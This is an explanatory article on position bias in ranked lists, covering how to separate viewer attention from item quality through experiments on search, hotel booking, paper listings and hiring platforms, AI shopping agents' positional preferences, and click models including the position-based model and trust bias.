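# Position bias in ranked lists: telling viewer attention apart from item quality

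## Why a higher rank can produce a better outcome for the same item

Position bias is the part of a difference in outcomes between items in a ranked list that comes from their positions rather than from the items themselves. Search engines, online shops, news feeds and hiring platforms all rank what they show, and the items near the top get most of the clicks, purchases, replies and job offers. They do better partly on merit, because whoever orders the list tries to put the best items first, and partly because people look at the top of a list more than the bottom and cannot click on an item they never see. Anyone who wants to learn from these outcomes, whether to improve the ranking or to check it for bias against a group of people, has to separate the effect of position from the effect of merit.

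### A recruiter and a list of candidates

Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, employs recruiters who search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about open jobs. In 2023 the company added an algorithm that predicts how well each CV matches a job posting and shows the recruiter a list of the best matches before they search by hand. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 jobs that recruiters handled between April 2023 and July 2025. Recruiters viewed about 106 CVs per job on average, clicked on about 24 and contacted about 23, counting both the suggested candidates and those from their own searches.

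In the Jobindex case, the recruiter is the viewer and the candidates are the items. The ranker is the person or algorithm that orders the list, and the score is the number used to sort it, here the predicted match. An item's rank, or position, is its place in the list. Rank 1 is at the top, so a higher rank has a lower number. The outcome is whatever the platform records for an item after showing it. At Jobindex that can be a click or a contact, but not a hire, because the company does not learn whether employers hire the people its recruiters contact.

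When a recruiter views only a hundred or so CVs out of 180,000, the search filters and the order of the results determine which ones. The order can matter even in a small pool. *The Initial Screening Order Problem* (Alvarez, Mastropietro and Ruggieri, 2023) draws on work with the human resources department of a large European company, where screening officers could sort applicants by fields such as last name. Some officers went through the whole pool and others only part of it. They aimed to spend about a minute on each applicant and mainly looked for people who met a set of minimum requirements.

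Suppose an officer has one place to fill and two applicants meet the requirements. If the officer stops at the first suitable person, the applicant listed first gets the place and the officer never evaluates the other. Reversing the order would reverse the result, although neither applicant has changed. If the list is alphabetical, coming first is not evidence of being the better candidate.

### One item, several possible outcomes

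The effect of rank on an item is defined by comparing the outcomes the item would have at different ranks. For one candidate in one recruiter's session, let Y(1) be the outcome the candidate would have at rank 1, Y(2) the outcome at rank 2, and so on. Statisticians call these potential outcomes. The effect of rank on this candidate is the difference between two of them, such as Y(1) − Y(5), with the candidate, the job and the recruiter held fixed. *Causal Estimation of Position Bias in Recommender Systems Using Marketplace Instruments* (Friedberg, Yao and colleagues, 2022) defines position effects at LinkedIn this way, averaging the difference over many requests for a single item and then over items.

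Each showing reveals only one of the potential outcomes. If the recruiter sees the candidate at rank 5, the platform records Y(5) but not the outcomes at other ranks. Showing the same candidate again at rank 1 does not fully solve this, because the next session will involve another recruiter, another job, or at least a recruiter who has already seen the candidate. The effect of rank therefore has to be estimated from averages over many showings, and comparing those averages works only if the items at rank 1 and rank 5 are alike in everything else that affects the outcome. Rankers are designed to place better items higher, so the items at the two ranks differ in quality.

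The causal effect of position can also be used for more than correcting click data. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) uses it to put a lower bound on a platform's power to steer its users. The more a change in display position alters what people consume, the higher this lower bound is.

### Why outcomes fall down a list

Viewers attend less to lower ranks. The attention probability of a rank is the chance that a viewer looks at the item there; the research literature on clicks calls this "examination". Item quality, as the term is used here, is the chance of a good outcome once the viewer does attend to the item. In the simplest of the formal models that a later section sets out, the chance of a good outcome is the product of the two:

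chance of a good outcome = attention probability at the item's rank × item quality

When an item gets no click, the viewer may have seen it and found it irrelevant, or may never have looked at it (*Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions*, 2018).

How steeply attention falls with rank depends on who is looking and why. Fabris, Rus and colleagues (2025), in *Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?*, warn against applying attention models from web search to hiring, because earlier studies found that recruiters explore further down their lists and search for longer than ordinary users do. The figure of about a hundred CVs per job at Jobindex is consistent with this.

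In most ranked lists, outcomes would decline with rank even if attention did not, because the ranker places the items it scores highest first. On Thumbtack, an online marketplace for plumbers, house cleaners and other professionals, the rate of customer contacts drops with each rank. Demsyn-Jones (2022) gives two possible causes in *Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine*: customers prefer higher results, and the company has some success at placing better matches near the top. Contact rates fell faster with rank than one of Thumbtack's internal estimates of quality, even in searches where the customer had scrolled through at least ten professionals. This suggests that rank matters even among results that have appeared on the screen, though it could also mean that the internal estimate misses things customers care about.

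*Sponsored Advertising in Labor Markets* (Filippas, Horton and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of rank from differences between applications in a field experiment on an online labour market. Workers could bid to "boost" an application into one of the top three places on an employer's list. For a randomly chosen control group of employers, the platform left the list in its usual order, so boosting changed nothing they saw. Boosted applications to these employers were still 101% more likely to end in a hire than other applications, a difference of 1.5 percentage points, evidently because workers boosted when they were a good match or had put in more effort. The higher rank by itself, without a label telling employers about the boost, raised the chance of a hire by a further 32.5%. Comparing the boosted applications at the top with the rest of the list would have attributed both effects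 to rank, even though the larger one came from which applications workers chose to boost. The same mistake is possible when an algorithm's score determines the order instead of workers' bids.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a list has five items, all of quality 0.30. The attention probabilities for ranks 1 to 5 are 0.80, 0.60, 0.45, 0.40 and 0.36. These probabilities, in rank order, form the attention curve.

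| Rank | Attention probability | Item quality | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.240 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.180 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.135 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.120 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.108 |

Moving an item from rank 5, the bottom of the list, to rank 1 more than doubles its chance of a good outcome, from 0.108 to 0.24, even though the item itself is unchanged.

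Suppose the items at ranks 1 and 2 belong to group A and the items at ranks 4 and 5 to group B. Group A's average outcome is (0.24 + 0.18) / 2 = 0.21, and group B's is (0.12 + 0.108) / 2 = 0.114. An observer who saw only the outcomes might conclude that group A's items were nearly twice as good, although the two groups are equal in quality. The gap comes entirely from exposure, the total attention a group receives because of its ranks, so the averages would swap if the groups swapped ranks. Exposure is 0.80 + 0.60 = 1.40 for group A and 0.40 + 0.36 = 0.76 for group B.

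### Why the raw slope misleads

In the example, the outcomes reveal the attention curve only because every item has the same quality. Attention and outcome at rank 5 are both 45% of their values at rank 1. If the attention curve stays the same but the ranker sorts five items of different quality, from 0.50 at the top to 0.20 at the bottom, the outcomes fall much faster. The table shows these figures alongside a rival explanation.

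| Rank | Observed outcome | Attention and quality, if the ranker has sorted by quality | Attention and quality, if all items are equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.80 × 0.50 | 0.80 × 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.240 | 0.60 × 0.40 | 0.48 × 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.135 | 0.45 × 0.30 | 0.27 × 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.100 | 0.40 × 0.25 | 0.20 × 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.072 | 0.36 × 0.20 | 0.144 × 0.50 |

As long as each item stays at its own rank, the platform cannot tell from the outcomes alone which explanation is right, however many showings it collects. It could find out by moving an item. At rank 1, the fifth item would have a 0.16 chance of a good outcome if the ranker has sorted by quality, but a 0.40 chance if all the items are equally good.

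An analyst who treats the raw decline in outcomes by rank as the attention curve will conclude that the items are equally good, whether or not they are. The observed outcome at rank 5 is 18% of the outcome at rank 1, so the analyst divides 0.072 by 0.18, gets 0.40, and concludes that the bottom item is as good as the top one. In the sorted list, the bottom item's quality is 0.20 and the top item's is 0.50. *Position Bias in Features* (Demsyn-Jones, 2024) explains the error more generally. Attention and relevance both decline down the list, so click rates by rank make attention seem to decline faster than it does. Thumbtack had made this mistake in practice. When the company began randomly swapping pairs of professionals in its search results, it found a much smaller effect of position than in its older, non-randomised data. Demsyn-Jones concluded that the company had been giving low-ranked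 professionals too much credit for their contacts and high-ranked ones too little.

Leaving position bias uncorrected is no safer. If two professionals of similar quality regularly appear in the same searches, one at rank 1 and the other at rank 15, the first will almost certainly get more contacts. A ranker that uses past contacts to measure quality will then keep them in that order, and the next round of data will seem to confirm it.

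The raw slope can also understate the effect of rank. On the LinkedIn page that suggests people to connect with, Friedberg and colleagues compared an ordinary regression with estimates that used chance variation in rank from a past experiment. The ordinary regression implied that moving up one rank raised the chance of an invitation by half a percentage point, while the experiment-based estimates ranged from 3.8 to 6.3 points. A cruder regression, which counted invitations per session, wrongly made the lower ranks look more favourable than the top ones. The researchers attribute these errors to confounding, meaning that other influences on invitations vary with rank. Differences between viewers are one likely source, since a person who scrolls a long way both sees more low-ranked candidates and has more chances to send invitations. LinkedIn also sorts by a blend of four predictions, only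 one of which is the chance of an invitation, so the people at the top need not be those the viewer most wants to invite.

Machine-learning systems that try to learn relevance and attention together from click logs face the same difficulty. A common design, the two-tower model, uses one neural network to predict relevance from an item's content and another to predict attention from its rank. *Understanding the Effects of the Baidu-ULTR Logging Policy on Two-Tower Models* (2024) explains that if the earlier ranker was good, rank strongly predicts relevance, and the model can rely on rank instead of learning from the content. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (2025) argues that confounding is not a satisfactory explanation, since the model takes both content and rank into account. It treats whether the data determine a unique answer as a separate question. In the table above they do not, so a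 better model would not help.

### Two questions

If the attention curve is known, an analyst can remove the part of an outcome difference that attention causes by rescaling each outcome to a common reference rank. The result is called a position-adjusted outcome. In the worked example, dividing the outcome at rank 5, 0.108, by 0.36 and multiplying by 0.80 gives 0.24, which is what the item would have received at rank 1. Estimating the curve is harder, because a good ranker places better items higher, so those items would get better outcomes even if every rank received equal attention. A popular way to lessen this problem is to compare only items at neighbouring ranks, where attention should differ less. *Matched Pair Calibration for Ranking Fairness* (Korevaar, McConnell and colleagues, 2023) explains that when two items are far apart in a list, position bias alone could account for the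 difference in their outcomes.

The other question is what any remaining gap means. A difference in outcomes between groups, such as men and women in a list of job candidates, becomes a fairness gap when someone cites it as evidence that the ranker treats the groups unequally. *An Outcome Test of Discrimination for Ranked Lists* (Roth, Saint-Jacques and Yu, 2021) describes an auditor who must judge a ranker from the candidates' order, groups and outcomes, without seeing everything the ranker knew about them. Even if this auditor could correct perfectly for attention, the groups might still differ in quality, and the ranker might have judged that quality correctly or incorrectly. Comparing only neighbours in the list does not settle this, because it also changes which candidates are compared.

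## What experiments show about attention and rank

The surest way to separate the effect of rank from the effect of quality is to change the order of a list without telling viewers and see whether they keep choosing the same items or the same positions. Researchers have done this with search results and hotels, and have also found lists of research papers whose order was already close to random. The experiments on people described here use data from 2002 to 2014, so their results are about the websites of that time. The newest measurements, from 2025 and 2026, are of AI agents that shop for people.

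### Where people look on a page of search results

In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005), Joachims, Granka and colleagues asked Cornell undergraduates to answer ten questions, such as where to find the route map for Greyhound buses, starting each search on Google. An eye-tracker recorded which results they looked at. In the first phase, the students saw Google's results in the usual order, and the researchers got usable recordings from 29 of them.

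The students mostly read from top to bottom. They looked at the first two results almost equally often, usually straight away, and less often at the third and below. Attention dropped again after about the sixth result, where the visible part of the page ended. Students who scrolled further looked at the remaining results fairly evenly, down to the tenth and last.

Viewers did not look at everything above the result they clicked. Before clicking the third result, they had looked at the second result 83% of the time and the first 74% of the time, though the eye-tracker missed some glances. A viewer who clicks one result may therefore not have seen an unclicked result above it.

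For the second phase, the researchers recruited 22 other students and randomly assigned each to one of three versions of Google: the usual order, the top two results swapped, or the whole page reversed. A server between Google and the browser made the changes, and no student suspected them. Eye-tracking worked for 16 students, six with the usual order and five with each altered version.

Under the usual order, the average rank of a clicked result was 2.66. Reversing a page of ten moves the result at rank r to rank 11 − r, so the average would have risen to 8.34 if clicks had followed the results and stayed at 2.66 if they had depended only on rank. It rose to 4.03, about a quarter of the way to 8.34. Students with reversed pages also looked further down the list and clicked less, 0.64 times per query instead of 0.80. Attention at a given rank therefore depends partly on the results above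 it, because a viewer who finds a good result at the top has less reason to continue.

### Equal attention, unequal clicks

The students looked at the top two results about equally often but clicked the first far more often. Google might have put the better result first, so the researchers had separate judges rate how promising each result looked from its title and summary. The researchers then counted the pages on which a student clicked exactly one of the top two.

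| Order shown | Better result listed first: clicks it won | Better result listed second: clicks it won |
|---|---|---|
| Google's usual order | 19 of 20 | 2 of 7 |
| Top two swapped | 15 of 16 | 7 of 17 |

The better result nearly always got the click when it was ranked first, but usually lost it when it was ranked second. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2007) conclude in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* that position substantially influences clicks, and conjecture that students trusted Google to put the best result first. The effect has the same direction in both orders, but its size is uncertain because the counts are small and the same student could be counted several times.

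This is a problem for the simple formula of attention times quality, under which two equally good results that viewers look at equally often should get equal clicks. If trust adds clicks at rank 1, an attention curve estimated from clicks includes both looking and trust, so it will be steeper at the top than one measured with an eye-tracker. The combined curve is more useful for correcting outcomes, because both effects come from rank and not from the item.

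### From the click to the purchase

A platform or an auditor usually cares about something beyond the click, such as a sale or a hire. Ursu (2016), in *The Power of Rankings*, used an experiment at the travel agency Expedia to test whether rank also affects bookings. The data cover 166,036 hotel searches between November 2012 and June 2013. In about 31% of them, Expedia showed the hotels in random order instead of by its own ranking.

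When hotels were listed in random order, those in the top five places were 6.2 percentage points more likely to get a click than similar hotels below rank 20. The advantage was 2.7 points for ranks 6 to 10, 1.4 points for ranks 11 to 15 and 0.8 points for ranks 16 to 20, so it roughly halved with every five places.

Once a customer had clicked, however, rank made no detectable difference to whether they booked. About 7% of clicks led to a booking, both near the top of the list and further down. The standard error implies that a move of 20 places changes this rate by no more than about 0.4 percentage points in either direction. Bookings per showing fell by about 0.012 percentage points for each place down the list. This is close to what we would expect if rank affected bookings only through clicks, since clicks per showing fell by 0.186 percentage points per place, and 7% of that is about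 0.013.

Under Expedia's own ranking, customers who clicked on a high-ranked hotel were more likely to book it than customers who clicked on a lower-ranked one. This difference was absent when the order was random, so Ursu attributes it to Expedia placing more suitable hotels at the top. Mistaking such a difference for an effect of rank may have inflated earlier estimates of the value of a higher position. Ursu put the average effect of one position at $2.64, and the version of *The Power of Rankings* published in 2018 put it at $1.92, while one earlier estimate from non-experimental data was as high as $35.

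Ursu also tested why people click near the top. Expedia often placed an advertisement for an unnamed discount hotel at ranks 5, 11, 17 and 23, which pushed the next hotel down a place without changing its order among the other hotels. Customers were less likely to click on a hotel when an advertisement had pushed it down. Ursu concludes that the effort of searching further explains this drop, because the advertisement should have made no difference if customers had been relying on Expedia's judgement of which hotels were best. This conclusion assumes that the advertisement did not itself draw customers away from the hotel below it. Trust could still matter on Google, where the top two results took equal effort to see but got unequal clicks.

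The Expedia result suggests using bookings per click as the outcome to study. Position bias fully affects bookings per showing but has little or no effect on bookings per click, so an analyst could compare hotels from different ranks without first estimating an attention curve. However, restricting the analysis to clicks leaves a smaller and more selective sample. The random-order data contain 58,501 clicks but only 3,930 bookings, and Expedia released only searches with at least one click and deliberately included extra searches that ended in a booking. Customers who click at rank 25 may also be unusually determined to book, which could hide a small penalty for low rank.

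The method also requires a real decision after the click. The recruiters at Jobindex contacted nearly everyone they clicked on, so an auditor would learn almost nothing about them from contacts per click. Rank can still affect final outcomes, despite the hotel result. Filippas and colleagues found that a higher place led to more hires, but they counted all the boosted applications, whether or not the employer had opened them, so their result is comparable to bookings per showing.

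### Papers that came first by chance

A paper's rank in a list can affect its citations, even though these often come years after the first click. Every Monday the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a US research organisation, emails a list of its new working papers to more than 23,000 subscribers. Until September 2015 it listed them in the order staff finished processing them, which authors could not predict. Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues (2017), in *It's Good to Be First*, found no relation between a paper's place and signs of quality such as a highly cited author. They compared papers within the same week, using 2,110 papers from 2013 and 2014 for views and downloads and 2,018 from 2012 and 2013 for citations.

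The paper listed first received 33% more views, 29% more downloads and 27% more citations. Since downloads rose about as much as views, readers who opened a paper's page seem to have been roughly as likely to download it whatever its place in the list, much as with hotel bookings. Most of the advantage remained in the citation count, so a late outcome can still be subject to position bias. Bookings per click were free of it because the calculation left out hotels that nobody had clicked on, whereas citations per paper include the papers that nobody opened.

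Attention and quality are harder to separate in the physics and astronomy listings of arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, because authors can influence where their papers appear. In the early 2000s, papers that arrived after 16:00 US Eastern time appeared in the next day's announcement, roughly in order of arrival, so an author who submitted just after the deadline had a good chance of coming first. Dietrich found in *The Importance of Being First* (2007) that astrophysics papers at or near the top later received significantly more citations, but he could not tell how much of this came from authors promoting their best work.

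Dietrich (2008) used submission times from the server's logs to compare papers in the top three places that had arrived within five minutes of the deadline with papers in the same places that had arrived more than an hour and a half after it. The late arrivals had almost certainly reached the top by chance. The comparison included only authors from North and South America, to exclude differences between continents, and left out the most and least cited papers. Papers timed to reach the top averaged 34.4 citations, papers there by chance averaged 26.2, and papers at ranks 26 to 30 averaged 22.0. Chance placement accounts for 4.2 citations, about a third, of the 12.4-citation gap between the timed papers and those at ranks 26 to 30.

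Haque and Ginsparg (2009) repeated the analysis with medians, which a few famous papers cannot distort, and extended it to two fields of high-energy physics. Their citation data cover papers announced from 2002 to 2004, and their data on downloads in the first days or weeks extend to papers announced up to March 2007. The table gives the advantage of first place over lower places.

| Field | Citations, all papers in first place | Citations, first by chance | Downloads, all papers in first place | Downloads, first by chance |
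|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics | +83% | +44% | +82% | +53% |
| High-energy physics, theory | +50% | +38% | +61% | +44% |
| High-energy physics, phenomenology | +100% | +71% | +58% | +46% |

In every row, the raw advantage overstates the effect of rank because authors who aimed for the top tended to have better papers. The citation percentages are coarse because the medians are small. For example, the 71% in the last row is the difference between 12 citations and 7. Haque and Ginsparg suggest that extra readers on the first day lead to a few early citations, which then attract more.

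Being last in a list can also be an advantage. The last paper in the NBER email received about 16% more views and 23% more downloads than its rank would predict, but no clear gain in citations. Haque and Ginsparg (2010), in *Last but not Least*, found that high-energy physics papers near the end of the arXiv announcement gained both readers and citations compared with papers in the middle. This may be partly because one of arXiv's web pages showed each day's papers in reverse order. Fewer than a fifth of web readers in high-energy physics used that page, but about 85% of those in computer science did. Readers who used it saw the paper recorded as last at or near the top. An analyst who relies on recorded rank needs to be sure that viewers saw the list in the recorded order.

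A dip in citations for papers in the middle of the list could also reflect time zones, since authors in Asia, whose papers received fewer citations on average, tended to submit in the middle of the arXiv day. When Haque and Ginsparg compared papers by region, they found that among European authors in high-energy theory, papers listed first by chance had a median of 12 citations and papers in the middle had 8, so geography does not explain the whole dip. Among North American authors in the same field, the medians were only 12 and 11. The evidence for an effect of rank is stronger in phenomenology, where the North American medians were 14 and 8.

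### How steep the fall is, and where

In these studies, the drop with rank is steepest near the top, but its shape depends on what is measured. On Google, people looked at the second result almost as often as the first but clicked on it much less often. In the NBER email, the first paper had a large advantage, the second had no statistically clear one, and views and downloads then declined by about 1% per place. Citations showed no steady decline after first place.

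Page layout affects where in a list attention falls steeply. On Google's results page, attention dropped visibly at the point where users had to start scrolling. The arXiv announcement printed full abstracts, so only two papers fitted on a screen, and in astrophysics the number of citations stopped falling after about the seventh place. A phone shows fewer items at once than a desktop monitor, so the drop should come higher in the list, but none of these studies compared devices.

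The reader's purpose and the length of the list may matter too. In NBER emails with more than 20 papers, first place raised views by 39%, compared with 30% in shorter emails. The increase was 25% in July and August, when academics may be less busy, and 37% in the rest of the year. Both differences are in the expected direction but small relative to the uncertainty in each figure.

Some items lose more than others from a low position. In hotel search, *Examining the Impact of Ranking on Consumer Behavior and Search Engine Revenue* (2014) reports that a worse position hurts higher-class hotels more, and that hotels with low customer ratings are more likely to benefit from a top position. A single attention curve for all items would correct some too much and others too little. If two groups of items differ in how much position affects them, the error would show up as a gap between the groups.

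### AI agents as viewers

AI shopping agents favour some positions on a page, even though they can receive all the products at once and don't need to scroll or get tired. The favoured positions depend on the model. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop that displays eight products in two rows of four. They shuffled the positions at random, varied prices, ratings and labels, and asked three models to buy one product from a screenshot of the page. Each model made between 3,700 and 4,000 choices.

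The table shows how often each model would choose the product in each position if all eight products were identical, calculated from the effects that Allouah and colleagues estimated. A model unaffected by position would choose each product 12.5% of the time.

| Model | Row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top | 11% | 27% | 23% | 15% |
| | Bottom | 3% | 8% | 7% | 5% |
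| GPT-4.1 | Top | 37% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| | Bottom | 13% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top | 13% | 8% | 20% | 17% |
| | Bottom | 9% | 6% | 14% | 12% |

All three models favored items in the top row, but the effect of column varied by model. The top left corner, which a platform might number as rank 1, was by far the best position with GPT-4.1 and close to average with the other two. With Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving an item from the bottom row to the top helped the seller about as much as halving the price. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same move helped far less.

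Products near the top still did better when the researchers gave the models a plain text list instead of the page, so the preferences did not come from the page's appearance alone. Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, favoured the third place over the first. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, tested several older models, such as GPT-4o, on a simpler task and found a milder preference. Given two products matched on price, rating and specifications, the models chose the first one in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, and in about 65% when little else separated the two. They warn that such a preference can look like indifference, because if each product comes first in half of the trials, an agent that always picks the first will choose each product half the time.

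Newer models have the same weakness. *Seeing Like a Shopper* (Kim, Baek and Lee, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Qwen3.8-Flash on images of shop shelves where each product was labelled with a letter. The top-left product in such images is usually also product A, so a preference for the position can't be distinguished from a preference for the letter. When the researchers moved the products and letters independently, they found both preferences. The letter A multiplied the odds of a choice by up to 8.8, and the models favoured the top of the image several times more strongly than people do. When the products in real shelf photographs were painted over, Qwen3.8-Flash still chose the first letter 45.3% of the time, compared with the 9.0% expected from even choice.

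The two preferences were similar across product categories, so Kim and colleagues could estimate them once for each type of image and subtract them. This brought Qwen3.8-Flash's figure down to 13.9%. A marketplace could correct its sales data for agents' habits in the same way, provided it knows which model made each purchase and repeats the estimate when the model changes. Allouah and colleagues found that the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the bottom row of the page, while the official release that replaced it favoured the top.

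## The standard models of attention down a list

To correct outcomes for rank, an analyst must predict how an item would have done elsewhere in the list. Web search researchers have developed a family of rules for this, called click models, although a "click" can stand for any recorded outcome. In the simplest model, attention depends only on rank. In others, it also depends on the items higher up and on what the viewer has already clicked. The choice of model matters because two models can fit the same clicks but give different estimates of which items are good.

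### The position-based model

Let A(k) be the attention probability at rank k, and let q be an item's quality. The position-based model is the formula behind the earlier examples:

chance of a click at rank k = A(k) × q

*User Browsing Models* (Srikant, Basu and colleagues, 2010) traces this model to a 2007 paper on search advertising by Richardson and colleagues. The model assumes that people click only on items they have looked at, and that the chance of looking depends on rank alone, not on the item, the viewer, the search or the rest of the list. Once a viewer looks at an item, its chance of a click is the same at every rank.

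Moving between two ranks therefore changes every item's clicks by the same proportion. In the worked example, attention is 0.80 at rank 1 and 0.36 at rank 5, so any item that drops from first to fifth loses 55% of its clicks. Halving every attention probability and doubling every quality would leave the predicted clicks unchanged, so clicks alone can be used to estimate the ratios of attention between ranks, but not how many people look at rank 1. Analysts often set attention at rank 1 to 1. An item's quality is then the click rate it would have at the top of the list, as Chapelle and Zhang (2009) explain in *A Dynamic Bayesian Network Click Model for Web Search Ranking*.

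The position-based model also has few probabilities to estimate. *Offline Evaluation of Ranking Policies with Click Models* (Li, Muthukrishnan and colleagues, 2018) compares it with a more general model in which every item has its own click probability at every rank. With 100 items and 10 ranks, the general model has 1,000 probabilities and the position-based model has 110. The simpler model may therefore predict better when data is limited, even if its assumptions are slightly wrong. The general model still does not account for how the other items in the list affect clicks.

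An analyst can check whether rank changes all items' clicks by the same proportion. If moving from rank 1 to rank 3 halves one item's clicks, it should halve every other item's clicks in the same search. Gollapudi and Panigrahy (2010), in *Revisiting the Examination Hypothesis with Query Specific Position Bias*, ran 218,143 such checks on a commercial search engine's logs. The longest checks linked ten items and ten ranks. The median discrepancy was at most about 1 in natural logarithms, a factor of 2.7. They considered this inconclusive, but saw mild support for the model because the discrepancies were less than a tenth of what they would expect from random numbers of the same size. That standard is lenient when clicks are rare, since four click rates of around 1% could depart from proportionality by a factor of 2.5 and still meet it.

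### Proportions, points and odds

Multiplying is only one way to combine rank with quality. An additive model adds or subtracts the same number of percentage points for every item at a given rank. The estimates from hotel search and LinkedIn, which give the effect of a place in percentage points, have this form. A log-odds model multiplies the odds of a click, meaning the chance of a click divided by the chance of no click. Kim and colleagues described AI agents' preference for the letter A in this way. With u for the item and b(k) for the rank, the log-odds formula is:

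chance of a click at rank k = 1 / (1 + exp(−u − b(k)))

In the worked example, one item's chance of a click falls from 0.24 at rank 1 to 0.108 at rank 5. The table shows what each model predicts, given that drop, for two other items moved from rank 1 to rank 5.

| Chance at rank 1 | Rank 5, multiplicative | Rank 5, additive | Rank 5, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 0.288 | 0.508 | 0.405 |
| 0.24 | 0.108 | 0.108 | 0.108 |
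| 0.04 | 0.018 | −0.092 | 0.016 |

The additive model predicts a negative probability for the weakest item. It can still summarise an average effect over similar items, but it works poorly for items that differ a lot. The log-odds model always gives a probability between 0 and 1, and Chapelle and Zhang note that it is easier to fit than the multiplicative one. Its disadvantage is that b(k) is no longer the chance that someone looks.

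The multiplicative and log-odds models give nearly the same results for rare outcomes, such as purchases or clicks on advertisements, but diverge when outcomes are common. If the log-odds model is right and an analyst uses the multiplicative correction, the strongest item's 0.405 at rank 5 is corrected to 0.405 / 0.45 = 0.90 at rank 1, but the true figure there is 0.64. If one group had many strong items low in the list, this error would make the group look better than it is.

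### Trust bias

The position-based model leaves out trust bias, the tendency to judge an item more favourably because it is ranked high. This bias may explain why students in the eye-tracking study favoured Google's first result.

Agarwal and colleagues proposed a model of trust bias in 2019. Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020), in *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work*, rewrote it in a simpler form and showed how to correct for it. Under trust bias, an item's chance of a click once seen changes with rank, so the model needs a measure of the item that stays fixed. Let r be the chance that the item really suits the viewer. A viewer who looks at rank k clicks with probability h(k) if the item is suitable and with probability m(k), by mistake, if it is not. Then:

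chance of a click at rank k = A(k) × [h(k) × r + m(k) × (1 − r)]

Collecting the terms that contain r gives a straight line for each rank:

chance of a click at rank k = slope(k) × r + intercept(k)

The slope is A(k) × (h(k) − m(k)) and the intercept is A(k) × m(k). The intercept is the click rate of a completely unsuitable item, which gets clicks only because viewers trust its place in the list. If viewers never click by mistake, the intercept is zero and the correction is again a simple division.

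The next table combines the attention curve from the worked example with click probabilities that Vardasbi and colleagues used in simulations. They based the pattern on Agarwal and colleagues' estimates from lists of five results. Suitable items get a click almost every time someone sees them, while mistaken clicks become much rarer further down. The 0.35 at rank 1 is the lower of the two trust levels they simulated, and the higher was 0.65.

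| Rank | Attention | Click if seen and suitable | Click if seen and unsuitable | Slope | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.504 | 0.280 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.313 | 0.025 |

If a weak item at rank 1 suits 5% of viewers and a better item at rank 5 suits 30%, their click rates are 0.305 and 0.119. Dividing each rate by the attention probability at its rank gives 0.38 for the weak item and 0.33 for the better one, which puts them in the wrong order. Subtracting the intercept and then dividing by the slope gives the correct values, 0.05 and 0.30.

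Vardasbi and colleagues proved that reweighting clicks by rank cannot remove trust bias in general. It would work only if trust raised correct and mistaken clicks by the same proportion. In the table, moving from rank 5 to rank 1 multiplies mistaken clicks by five but barely changes correct ones. Their correction therefore also counts showings that end without a click. At rank 1, each click adds 1.43 to an item's total and each showing without a click subtracts 0.56, so that the average over many showings comes out at r. Where the slope is close to zero, viewers click on suitable and unsuitable items almost equally often, so the clicks reveal little about the item.

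Trust raises clicks by a larger factor for weak items than for strong ones. Moving from rank 5 to rank 1 multiplies clicks by 7.5 for the item that suits 5% of viewers, but by only 3.6 for the item that suits 30%.

How much trust matters probably varies between websites. In an economics paper on internet search, Glick and colleagues found that rank affects clicks partly because attention is scarce, but mainly because users rely on the search engine's reputation in place of the individual websites' reputations. On Expedia, by contrast, Ursu attributed the effect of rank to the effort of searching further.

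### Curves that differ by query

The position-based model uses one attention curve for every search, but people search for different reasons. Someone who types the name of a company usually wants a particular website, while someone who types "voice recognition" may want to look at several. Gollapudi and Panigrahy therefore fitted a separate curve to each query. They took logarithms to turn the product of attention and quality into a sum, then found the values that best matched the click rates of the same pages at different ranks.

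The curves differed widely. As a fraction of attention at rank 1, attention at rank 6 was 0.0001 for "yahoofinance", 0.015 for "winzip", 0.29 for "writing desks", 0.79 for "dental insurance" and 0.93 for "brain tumor symptoms". Except for the steepest group, most of the curves had much the same shape and differed only in how strongly they fell, so a single number could describe each. This common shape implies attention of 0.69 at rank 2 and 0.23 at rank 10 for "writing desks", and 0.93 and 0.76 for "dental insurance".

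Fitting a curve to each query reduced the average error in predicted click rates from 39% to 29%, but it requires far more data, because the same pages must appear at different ranks for the same query. Of 128,211 queries, only 2,614 had records that connected all ten ranks. This is even harder for a job portal that treats each vacancy as a separate query, since a vacancy may have only one recruiter viewing its list.

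Chapelle and Zhang argue that clicks fall faster in some searches because the top result is better, and that the type of query has no separate effect. In one of their examples, users in Britain searched for "myspace". When the search engine put www.myspace.com first, 97% of searches led to a click on it. When it came second, below uk.myspace.com, only 11% did. On average a page got about twice as many clicks at rank 1 as at rank 2, so a log-odds model that adjusted only for rank used the 11% to predict a click rate of 21% at the top. The prediction was far too low because hardly anyone looked at www.myspace.com when another excellent page came first.

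The steep curve will still apply after someone reorders the list if it belongs to the query, but if it comes from a strong item at the top, it will change when that item moves. Gollapudi and Panigrahy acknowledge that viewers may stop looking once they have seen a good result, but their model does not allow for this.

### The cascade model

In the cascade model, attention to an item depends on the items above it. The viewer starts at rank 1 and decides whether to click each item before moving to the next, stopping for good at the first click or the end of the list. The screening officer in the earlier example, who stopped at the first suitable applicant, behaved this way.

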